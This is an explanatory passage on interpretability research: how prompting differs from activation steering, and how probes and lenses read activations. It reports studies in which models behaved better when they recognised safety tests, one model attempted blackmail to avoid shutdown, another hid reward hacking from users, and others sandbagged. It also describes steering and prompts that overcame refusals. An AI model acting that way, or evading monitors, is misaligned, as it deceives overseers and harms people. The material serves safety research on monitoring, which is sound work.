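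Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this into a theorem about BERT, an early transformer. Their subject was probes for grammatical properties, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. They measured what the activations R reveal about such a property T by their mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

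H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. Processing data can't add information, so the activations contain no more information about T than the sentence does. If different sentences always have different activations, one can in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so both contain the same amount of information about T. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that, on this measure, searching activations for syntax is "nonsensical".

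They had to assume that no two sentences share their activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the corresponding claim for standard language models, except at weight settings that ordinary random initialisation and training have zero probability of reaching. They also made billions of comparisons on six models and never found two prompts with the same activation at the last token. Their program for recovering a prompt from its activations tries tokens at the first position until one gives the right activation, then repeats this at each later position.

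The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes. Rounding doesn't answer the objection, because if it gave two texts the same activations, someone who had only the activations would know less than someone who had the text.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns properties of the sentence, and a safety team usually wants to know about the model. The text and the weights together determine the activations. Prompt A produces the activation (3, 1, 1) in the original toy model and (1, 1, 3) in its twin. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of the two to run. A transcript of any length contains no information about the toss, while the activation for prompt A reveals the result, which is one bit of information. Pimentel and colleagues' calculation leaves out this bit because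 it holds the weights constant.

Anyone with both the text and the weights can compute the activations by running the model's layers on the text and taking out the intermediate results. This requires access to the model's internals, and using the results as data is direct reading, even if it happens later. Nikolaou and colleagues' program needs the same access because it must compute an activation for every token it tries. A monitor that receives only saved transcripts, but replays them through a copy of the model and applies a probe, also reads activations directly. If it replays them through a different model, it reads that model's latent space.

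Once somebody has written to a model's activations, the text and the weights are not enough to determine what those activations are. For example, setting the original toy model's unused third coordinate to 50 does not change the text, the weights or the logits. Only the activation from that run shows the interference.

This case also shows that engineers can carry out the substitution test. The test requires different activations for the same text, which may seem impossible, but engineers can produce them by editing a run or building a twin. Philosophers disagree about whether, and in what sense, an intervention must be possible before it can support a causal claim, but that disagreement hardly affects this test because the intervention can actually be made.

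Another reply to the objection is that activations may make information easier to extract, even if they add none. Pimentel and colleagues accept this but say that ease of extraction is hard to define. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, tried to measure this ease with a theory of "usable" information, roughly what a given kind of probe can extract. They measured how much usable information the activations contain beyond a baseline, such as the word's identity. On this measure, properties like part of speech remained accessible in deeper layers than researchers had thought.

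How much this helps in practice varies. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods in which one language model answers questions about another's activations. On a common set of factual questions, the better method averaged 64 percent with Llama 3 and 61 percent with Ministral. With only the input text, the same models scored 64 and 68 percent. Most of the questions were about facts such as a country's currency, which a model can work out from the text and some general knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest a check similar to the experiment with the twin. It uses inputs to which the two models would respond differently, and tests whether the answering model changes its response when it receives the other's activations.

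## Does a prompt operate on the latent space?

By the definition just given, a prompt does not operate on the latent space, because it changes the text. Anyone who thinks otherwise will see this as winning by definition. Their argument is short:

1. Changing a prompt changes the model's activations.
2. Whatever changes a model's activations operates on its latent space.
3. So changing a prompt operates on the latent space.

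The conclusion follows, and premise 1 is true. Two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, so even an extra comma has some effect there, and the effect can be large. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six models the same texts or pictures with different instructions, such as to name a story's topic or the emotion it expresses. The instruction had little effect on activations in early layers, but the effect grew almost steadily with depth. The instruction also changed which items had similar activations, in a way that suited the question.

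The dispute is therefore about premise 2. The best support for that premise comes from recent work that describes a prompt's effect as an intervention on activations, or matches that effect by intervening on activations.

### A prompt written as steering

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compare a plain question with the same question plus an instruction, for example to flatter the user. The model first writes a reply to the version with the instruction. They then run that reply through the model twice, once after each version, and subtract the activations token by token. For token i of the reply,

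Aᵢ(with instruction) = Aᵢ(without instruction) + Δᵢ

This has the same form as the steering equation, with Δᵢ in place of the steering vector. It is exact for any prompt, because Δᵢ is the difference between the two activations. In the toy model, switching from prompt A to prompt B has the same effect on the final activation as adding (−2, 1, −1).

In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the instruction to flatter produced a large Δᵢ at some tokens of the reply and a very small one at others. Δᵢ was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could have turned towards flattery or away from it. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at the same strength to every token, so it reproduces the prompt's effect poorly.

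Heyman and Vandeputte built a better copy, which they call Prompt Steering Replacement. It keeps a single direction z but works out the strength separately for each token, from the activation A that is already there:

A + α · λ(A) · z, where λ(A) = max(0, w · A + b)

The vectors z and w and the number b come from training on runs with and without the instruction, and α sets the overall strength. One version steers at a single layer and another at every layer.

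On a test of three unwelcome traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), the single-layer version scored 91 with the small Llama model at a fixed level of coherence, while a standard constant vector scored 46. A constant vector trained to imitate the prompt's activations scored 79, so most of the gain came from the training rather than from varying the strength. The all-layer version outscored the prompt itself slightly on two models and clearly on a third.

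Formatting instructions were harder to imitate. With one Gemma model, prompting achieved 86 percent accuracy and the best replacement achieved 72 percent. For several kinds of instruction, training hardly brought the activations closer to those produced by the prompt, which suggests that a single direction cannot capture the effect. Some instructions also contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write, that this kind of steering cannot represent.

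Where the imitation worked, it could be very close. For the flattery instruction in the small Llama model, from layer 10 onwards, the all-layer version came closer to the prompt's activations than a paraphrase of the instruction did.

### One altered token in place of an added one

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves a more specific result about attention. It addresses whether changing the activation of a token already in the prompt can have the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the end.

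A head's output is a weighted average of the values at the positions it attends to. Take a context of two tokens with values 10 and 0 and weights 2 and 1, before the head rescales the weights to add up to one. (Real values are vectors, but single numbers are enough here.) Now add a prompt token with value 4 and weight 1. The output becomes

(2 × 10 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 4) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 6

Without the prompt token, one can get the same output by giving the original token with value 10 a new value of 8 and a new weight of 3:

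(3 × 8 + 1 × 0) / (3 + 1) = 6

Zhu and Zhu show that adding a single vector to a token's activation can produce both the required value and the required attention weight. This requires a direction in activation space that changes how much attention the token receives without changing the value it contributes.

The theorem covers one head at one layer and holds the other activations fixed, including the one at the position that receives the head's output. If that receiving activation changes, the same vector still gives an exact match for a certain family of activations. Outside that family, the possible error grows in proportion to the distance from it. The family tends to shrink as the prompt gets longer or more tokens are steered. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the errors tended to grow with the number of tokens, as the theory predicts.

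In an ordinary run, the other activations would also change, and Zhu and Zhu explicitly leave open whether steering could match a prompt throughout a whole model.

Still, their result suggested testing whether steering, like a prompt, could act only at the start of a reply. Prefix Steering adds an existing steering vector at the last token of the prompt, sometimes continues for a few more tokens, and then stops. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control of steering the whole reply, while doing less damage to the model's general abilities. It even influenced how a model formatted its final answer to a maths problem after a stretch of unsteered reasoning.

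Zhu and Zhu do not know why the effect lasts. A changed internal state may persist, or the first few altered words may become part of the context and influence the rest. Prefix Steering is direct writing either way, since it begins by changing an activation while the text stays the same. But if the altered words sustain the effect, most of the influence on the reply passes through text.

### Shared beliefs and implicit weights

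Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put prompting and steering into one equation. They treat a model as having a degree of belief in a concept c, such as "I am playing a psychopath", as against its opposite c′. After the model has processed a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

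The first term on the right is the model's prior belief, before any evidence from the prompt, and the last term is the evidence in the prompt. On this account, examples in the prompt add to the evidence, while steering changes the prior belief. Because the terms are added together, more of one can make up for less of the other.

Suppose the prior odds of a behaviour are 1 to 99, which is a log-odds of −4.6. Examples in the prompt add 3, raising the log-odds to −1.6, or a probability of 0.17. Steering adds another 2, raising them to 0.4, or a probability of 0.60. A modest increase in log-odds can therefore change behaviour suddenly if the model is already near even odds.

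To test this, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make various statements. They gave it up to 128 examples of answers that matched a persona and steered it at different strengths. Across five personas, the equation's predictions for steering strengths that weren't used to fit it had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities of answering "yes" or "no". This is a close fit, but two interventions can have the same effect on those probabilities and still lead to different activations, as prompts A and C do in the toy model.

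Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, find an equivalence with changing the weights instead. Let a be the output of attention for some token when part of the prompt is missing, and a + d the output when that part is present. The MLP begins by multiplying this output by a matrix W. Now leave the text out and change the matrix by

ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² is the squared length of a. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W d, so (W + ΔW) a = W (a + d). The MLP receives exactly what it would have received with the text present. The change is "rank-1", meaning that it consists of one column vector multiplied by one row vector, and some methods for editing facts in a model make changes of the same kind.

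This is the simplest case, which leaves out the residual connection. Dherin and colleagues also treat full stacks of layers. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the original result to every position, later layers and layer normalisation, and tests it on simple regression problems. But ΔW differs for each token and is never applied. Dherin and colleagues describe it as part of a computation "that is never performed on the hardware".

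### Why the equivalences do not settle it

If prompting counted as an operation on activations because it can be described equivalently as steering, it would also count as an operation on weights, because it can be described equivalently as a weight update. Yet a user who types a question has not edited the model's weights. Both descriptions are of the prompt's effect, not of what the user did.

Another problem with using Heyman and Vandeputte's equation to support premise 2 is that any vector equals any other vector plus the difference between them. One could compare a model before and after fine-tuning in the same way and call fine-tuning a kind of steering. Heyman and Vandeputte learned about prompts by measuring the differences, which required reading activations directly.

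Premise 2 is also too broad. Correcting a spelling mistake changes activations, as does a filter that deletes a suspicious sentence before the model receives it. If these operate on the latent space, so does everything else people do to a language model's input, and the phrase no longer distinguishes one method from another. People can use it that way, but then a safety team can't learn from it what access a method needs or what the method could detect.

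The work on replacement models and attention heads shows that someone who can write to activations can at least partly imitate a prompt. This is not very surprising, since with full access one could copy the prompt's activations outright. But prompting and direct writing are the same kind of operation only if prompts can also reach every state that writing can reach, which this work does not show.

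### States that no prompt produces

They almost certainly can't, as Mishra and colleagues proved in their work on steering. Suppose the toy model accepts only the prompts A, B and C.

| Source of the final activation | Final activation | Probability of "yes" | Does an unaltered prompt produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (3, 1, 1) | 0.88 | Yes |
| Prompt B | (1, 2, 0) | 0.27 | Yes |
| Prompt A plus (−2, 2, 0) | (1, 3, 1) | 0.12 | No |
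| Prompt A plus (−2, 1, −1) | (1, 2, 0) | 0.27 | Yes, prompt B |

Steering prompt A by (−2, 2, 0) makes the model answer "no", as it does for prompt B, but no prompt produces the resulting activation. The last row shows that steering can also produce exactly the same activation as a prompt. The proof has to show that such a match practically never happens in a real model.

The argument starts with the number of possible prompts. This number is finite because a model has a finite vocabulary and accepts text of limited length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and at most 1,000 tokens in a prompt, there are roughly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. Even with no limit on length, prompts would be countable, meaning that one could arrange them all in a numbered list. Each prompt gives one activation at a given layer and position. The states that prompts can reach are therefore a countable set of points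 in a continuous space, and almost all of the space consists of what Mishra and colleagues call holes.

Counting is not enough, because a steered activation is a prompt's activation plus a vector, rather than a random point in the space. The sum might equal another prompt's activation.

Mishra and colleagues therefore consider the squared distance between the steered activation and the activation of some other prompt, as a function of the weights and the steering vector. This function is real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting. The case with no steering rules out the first possibility, because Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown that distinct prompts almost surely have distinct activations.

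So for any one pair of prompts, the probability of an exact match is zero. There are only countably many pairs, so the probability that any pair matches exactly is also zero. Ordinary training doesn't undo this, as in the work of Nikolaou and colleagues.

But actual steering vectors are not random. Researchers commonly subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. This vector depends smoothly on the weights, so the same argument works if the activations differ for at least one setting of the weights. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand. They assume that the prompts in the two sets are not all the same length, and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a set. The second assumption fails for many chat models, whose prompts all open with the same formatting tokens. But tokens common to both sets tend to cancel in the subtraction,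 so the conclusion probably still holds.

Someone could also deliberately choose a vector to match another prompt's activation, like (−2, 1, −1) in the table. Mishra and colleagues show that the match almost surely fails at the next token.

The researchers looked for prompts that matched steered activations in three small models, which they steered either to stop refusing requests or to take on an "evil" persona. Nikolaou and colleagues' program for recovering prompts from activations worked on the unsteered activations but failed at the first token every time on the steered ones. When the researchers made it pick the nearest token anyway, it usually rebuilt the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply.

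The program assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, so the researchers also tried longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of the model complying with harmful requests. In the Llama model, 32 or more examples often overcame the refusals, as steering did, but adding examples moved the activations further from the steered ones.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out exact equality but doesn't establish how close a steered state can be to one that a prompt produces. In the toy model, no prompt produces the state (1.0001, 2, 0), yet it is practically the same as prompt B's. Mishra and colleagues leave this question to later work. The steered states in their experiments were far from any they found with a prompt, but they used the same vector at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte trained replacement models that came closer to a prompt's activations than a paraphrase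 did. The distance between steered states and those a prompt can produce therefore seems to depend a good deal on the steering method.

The proof also doesn't cover quantised models, which use low-precision numbers to save memory. Rounding makes exact matches possible in principle, but Mishra and colleagues found none when they repeated their experiments on a four-bit version of the Llama model.

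The theorem is also about internal states, not replies. In one caption, the researchers go further and write that steered behaviour "is not exhibited by any real prompt". That is true only if "behaviour" means the activations. In another test, they pasted a steered reply into the prompt and told the model to copy it, and it did so word for word, with different activations.

If steering makes a model comply with a dangerous request, safety teams therefore can't conclude that a user could achieve the same with words. They can't rule it out either, since the long prompts also overcame refusals. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting weaknesses to steering and to prompts separately, which seems right regardless of the proof.

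### Soft prompts and text found by gradient search

A soft prompt is a short series of trained vectors that an engineer feeds into the model alongside the user's text, as if they were the embeddings of extra tokens. These vectors need not match any token in the vocabulary.

Despite the name, soft prompts are better classed as direct writing. They are vectors that enter where the latent space begins, and they change the activations without changing the text. Nobody can type them into a chat window. They also leave the model's own weights unchanged, though one could still call them a form of fine-tuning because they come from training and the engineer reuses them from one text to the next. Mishra and colleagues took theirs from a software library for fine-tuning.

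The proof also doesn't cover soft prompts, because their values can vary continuously and so the counting argument doesn't apply. Mishra and colleagues tried between 1 and 15 soft tokens, but none of these prompts reproduced the steered replies. Replacing the soft tokens with the nearest real ones didn't work either.

One also cannot expect to translate a soft prompt back into words. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers only inputs made of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that models are not invertible for arbitrary inputs. An input constructed to produce the same output as a given text is generally not guaranteed to resemble that text.

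Using text found by gradient search is prompting. An engineer uses gradients to choose which tokens to try next, but the result is a string of real tokens. Anyone can paste that string into a chatbot, however strange it looks, and every state it produces is prompt-reachable.

The search that found the string may operate on the latent space, even though the string itself is only text. A search for a string that produces a particular output needs gradients, and therefore deep access to the model, but it doesn't use activations as its data. A search for a string that matches a given activation reads activations directly. The program that Nikolaou and colleagues built does this, and can optionally use gradients to choose which tokens to try first. A team that says it "attacked the latent space" with such a string should say whether its search targeted an output or an activation.

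### "Navigating" the latent space

Every prompt leads a model to some activations and not others. People who give advice on prompting sometimes say that special wording "navigates" a model's latent space or unlocks a hidden region of it, but in this sense any wording does the same. Special wording can't reach states that text cannot reach, because it is itself text.

A special phrase might change a model's activations more than a plain request for the same thing, or in a different way. To test this, a researcher could run both versions, record the activations, and compare the difference between them with the difference between two ordinary paraphrases. The researcher could then apply the recorded change to a run with the plain wording and see whether the reply changed too. Cheng and Kriegeskorte did something similar when they replaced a single layer's activation at the last input token with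 a prediction of what it would have been under another instruction. A user who sees only replies can't run these tests, and a better reply doesn't show which activations led to it.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte's results also suggest that an instruction partly changes how items are arranged in the latent space, which makes "navigation" a misleading picture because it implies a fixed arrangement. Shifting all the activations by one vector, or rotating and rescaling them together, explained much of the effect of a new instruction. But closely matching the new pattern of similarities between items required a more general transformation that mixes coordinates and can stretch some directions more than others.

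Holtzman and Tan defend prompting without claiming that it operates on the latent space. They say that the phrase "think step by step" calls up "a rich cluster of associations" from training rather than specifying a precise direction in activation space. They see some advantage in this vagueness, since researchers often have only a rough idea of what they are looking for. In their view, prompting is scientific because it can test claims that might turn out false, such as that adding this phrase improves a model's accuracy in mathematics. They call this prompt science, as opposed to prompt engineering, where people try wordings until one works and don't ask why. Even models' sensitivity to small changes in wording is useful, they argue, because it helps researchers find out what a model responds to.

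None of this depends on premise 2, and the defence is stronger without it. Their claim that language models "do not suffer from observer effects", which would give prompting studies an advantage over psychology, is less convincing. Mishra and colleagues mention a counterexample from Anthropic, in which a Claude 4.5 model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests but gave more when researchers used steering to suppress its awareness of being tested. In one trial, the steered model misbehaved 8 percent of the time. It was almost certainly in states that no prompt produces, so the 8 percent does not estimate how often users would encounter misbehaviour. But the result does suggest that the model did well on the tests partly because it recognised them, which its replies alone had not revealed.

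## Probes and lenses: reading information from activations

If a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it, researchers can look for that recognition in its activations, mostly with probes and lenses. They use a probe to answer one question chosen in advance, such as whether a statement is false. A lens turns an activation into something a person can read, usually a ranked list of words, without the researcher having to pick a question first. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) defines lenses loosely enough that their output is only "maybe causally relevant".

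### How to train a probe

To train a probe, a researcher first collects texts whose labels are known, for example 1,000 statements and a note of which are true. The researcher runs the model on each text and saves the activation at one layer and one token position. A fitting program then looks for a vector w and a number b that predict the labels from the saved activations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe has the formula

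p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the activation and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text has the property. The program adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the prediction error and leaves the model's own weights alone. The researcher then checks the probe on texts that played no part in the training. Applying a finished probe takes one multiplication per coordinate and a sum, which is almost nothing compared with running the model.

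Suppose A is the only one of the toy model's three prompts with a spelling mistake. A probe with w = (0, 0, 10) and b = −5 gives A a probability of 0.993 and gives B and C 0.007, so it detects the mistake perfectly. To erase what the probe relies on, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along w:

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

For prompt A, this changes (3, 1, 1) to (3, 1, 0). Both logits stay the same, because the model doesn't use the third coordinate.

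Now suppose the correct answer to A and C is "yes" and the correct answer to B is "no". A probe with w = (1, −1, 0) and b = 0 also classifies every prompt correctly. Erasing its direction turns the activations for A, B and C into (2, 2, 1), (1.5, 1.5, 0) and (3, 3, 0), and the probability of "yes" becomes 0.5 for all three, so the model does use this information. Both probes are perfectly accurate, so their accuracy does not show which information the model uses.

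### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Accuracy can also mislead because a flexible probe may learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

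They tried this with parts of speech and ELMo, a language model from before transformers became common. A linear probe was about 97 percent accurate on the real labels and 71 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer was just as accurate on the real labels but scored about 93 percent on the random ones, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues recommend the simplest probe that works, and they cite a finding by Sutter and colleagues that a complex enough mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to carry out a chosen algorithm.

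Control tasks do not test whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested this with *Amnesic Probing*, which applies the erasure from the toy example to real models. In real models, one projection is rarely enough because a property can lie along many directions. They trained a probe, projected its direction out of the activations, and repeated both steps on what was left until linear probes could no longer predict the property. Then they measured how well BERT could still identify the word at each position.

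For broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, this meant removing 264 of the 768 dimensions, and BERT's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 62. Removing that many dimensions does some damage whatever they contain, but removing 264 random ones lowered accuracy only to about 90 percent. A probe could also find the starts of phrases with about 85 percent accuracy, but erasing that information did no harm.

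Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into either outcome. If performance is unchanged, the model may still have used the erased information, because other parts may compensate for its loss, as they do for a missing attention head. Erasure can also leave some of the information behind, or remove something else whose loss may be the real cause of a drop in performance.

Harding's conditions for a representation (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) help with the last problem because they require more than damage to the model's performance. In the toy model, the direction (1, −1, 0) meets the first two. To test for misrepresentation, we replace the part of B's activation along this direction with the corresponding part of A's, which changes (1, 2, 0) to (2.5, 0.5, 0) and raises the probability of "yes" from 0.27 to 0.88. The model now gets B wrong, as expected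 if it had misrepresented B as a question like A, whereas erasure alone would only have made its answer uncertain. The spelling direction meets only the first condition, since copying the third coordinate from one prompt to another never affects the answer.

### Three lenses

The best-known lens is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes an activation h from an intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

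logit lens: softmax(W norm(h))

Here W is the matrix of stored vectors that produces the logits, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. This works to some extent because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, but it assumes that intermediate layers use the same direction for each word as the last layer does. That assumption is reasonable near the end of a model and poor near the beginning.

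The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues presented in 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens: softmax(W norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts the tuned lens's matrix A and vector b so that the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. This treats the best translation of an activation as the one that best predicts the output, which may be the wrong aim for someone who wants to know what the model computes on the way there.

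In July 2026, Anthropic published a third kind, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in a long paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It has the same form but a different matrix:

Jacobian lens: softmax(W norm(Jh))

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

The fraction is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final activation at position t′ changes with coordinate j of the intermediate activation at position t. The average is over every position t, every position t′ from t onward, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

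The toy model can show what J adds. Give it an earlier layer where the activation for prompt A is (1, 1, 1), and let the rest of the computation add twice the third coordinate to the first, which produces the familiar (3, 1, 1). Applied to the earlier layer (and leaving out norm), the logit lens gives "yes" and "no" a logit of 1 each and puts the probability of "yes" at 0.5. The matrix of derivatives is

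| | From 1st coordinate | From 2nd | From 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1st coordinate | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| To 2nd | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To 3rd | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 1) gives (3, 1, 1), so the Jacobian lens produces the correct probability, 0.88. This depends on the remaining computation being the same linear step for every prompt. If the remaining computation doubled and added the third coordinate for half of all prompts and ignored it for the rest, the average matrix would have a 1 in place of the 2. The lens would then give a probability of 0.73 for this activation, while the model's actual probability would be either 0.88 or 0.5, depending on the prompt.

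Real layers are not linear, so the Jacobian lens is always an approximation. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse its bias and conclude that its readings mostly concern what the model may write soon, even though the average includes distant tokens. Elie reports a similar result in *J-space, open models*, an informal write-up of experiments run largely by an AI model. At most a quarter of a small change's immediate effect reached even the next token. Elie also cautions that the lens's matrix depends on which texts are included in the average.

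*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the method, compares the lenses on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", using a small version of Google's Gemma with 34 layers. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, then gave way to words such as "legs" and "claws".

Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on six sets of prompts where the intermediate step was known but appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these steps best in every set, though its lead over the logit lens was sometimes modest. The tuned lens came last. It tended to show the answer instead of the intermediate step, and in the early layers A had almost no effect, so the lens relied on b, which is the same for every text. However, the tuned lens was the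 best of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. A researcher who wants to know when a model's answer becomes settled may still have reason to prefer the tuned lens.

### Anthropic's workspace experiments

The Jacobian lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Most of their paper tests whether the J-space works like a "global workspace". In global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. In an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities to the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues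 take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and most of their evidence can be judged without settling that question.

The central experiments test whether a word read with the lens affects the model's answer by editing the activations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the expected new answer the top prediction 70 percent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

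Swapping the middle step (the animal) took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the answer (the number of legs), which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then computes the number of legs. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the direction for "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

In a further test, the researchers found directions by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same middle step, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when the researchers held the relevant J-space part fixed. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the lens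 finds something with a special role in the model, because the researchers found the directions without using the lens.

Exchanging France for China could change the capital, language and continent that the model gave, as one would expect if many processes used the same representation. But swaps like this worked less well than the earlier ones. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, they succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where the original word was weak in the lens's reading before the swap. Swaps of number words often failed, perhaps because the model represents small numbers differently.

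The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy dropped to near zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step. It barely fell on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. Accuracy on math problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

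The most striking safety experiment used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", and also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and similar words. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 percent to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

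This looks like strong evidence that silent recognition of the test had restrained the model, though some of the effect may have come from the model's written reasoning. Removing the direction for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word, and the reasoning it writes affects what it does next. The experiment can't separate these two routes. In the other runs the model still refused, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

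The lens also revealed traces of objectives that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that graded it and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of replies, even when the question was a simple multiplication. They never appeared in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither word at the same positions. It is unclear how well this carries over to objectives that arise by accident, because deliberate training may leave unusually plain traces.

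### What a lens can miss

The lens can show a word that the model isn't using for its current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish without naming the language. The lens showed "Spanish" both when the model had to continue the passage and when it had to name a famous author who wrote in that language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

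A lens can also miss information that the model has, even when the model is using it. When the model continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping them changed the answer.

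Some of these gaps come from the lens's design. It has directions only for single tokens, so a concept like "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Barez and colleagues note that if only "photo" appears for "photoperiodism", nobody can tell which concept it belongs to. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens fails there or those layers contain nothing suitable for it to read. They also point out that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as the line breaks did. They do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring, and their results seem to support that.

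Better lenses may close some of the gaps. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the R-lens computes the derivatives differently without changing the model's forward run, and gives cleaner readings in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built on it in October with the J++ lens. The original lens weights every position equally in the average, including some with very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a matrix for each cluster, and combines these into one matrix per layer, using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out words that turn up spuriously. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it reveals intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier version, but they call this preliminary and give no figures in the update. A better average doesn't help with concepts that have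 no single-token name, and the same limit applies when researchers use the Jacobian lens to interpret individual neurons.

### Lie detectors and safety monitors

A probe can detect a property that has no single-word name, provided that somebody has labelled examples of it. This makes probes attractive as monitors. Lying is an obvious target, but a difficult one. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two earlier methods for detecting whether a model takes a statement to be true. Probes trained on plain statements did poorly on similar statements containing "not". They had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the training examples but not elsewhere.

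The other method used no labels and looked for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one, as they should if the direction represents truth. Levinstein and Herrmann object that many other properties meet this requirement. For example, "most people believe this" usually holds for a statement or its negation but not for both. They conclude only that these probes had not found beliefs in language models, not that the models have none.

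Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied deception more directly in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained a linear probe on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, using simple statements that the model made under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They tested it on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive replies when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary chat replies.

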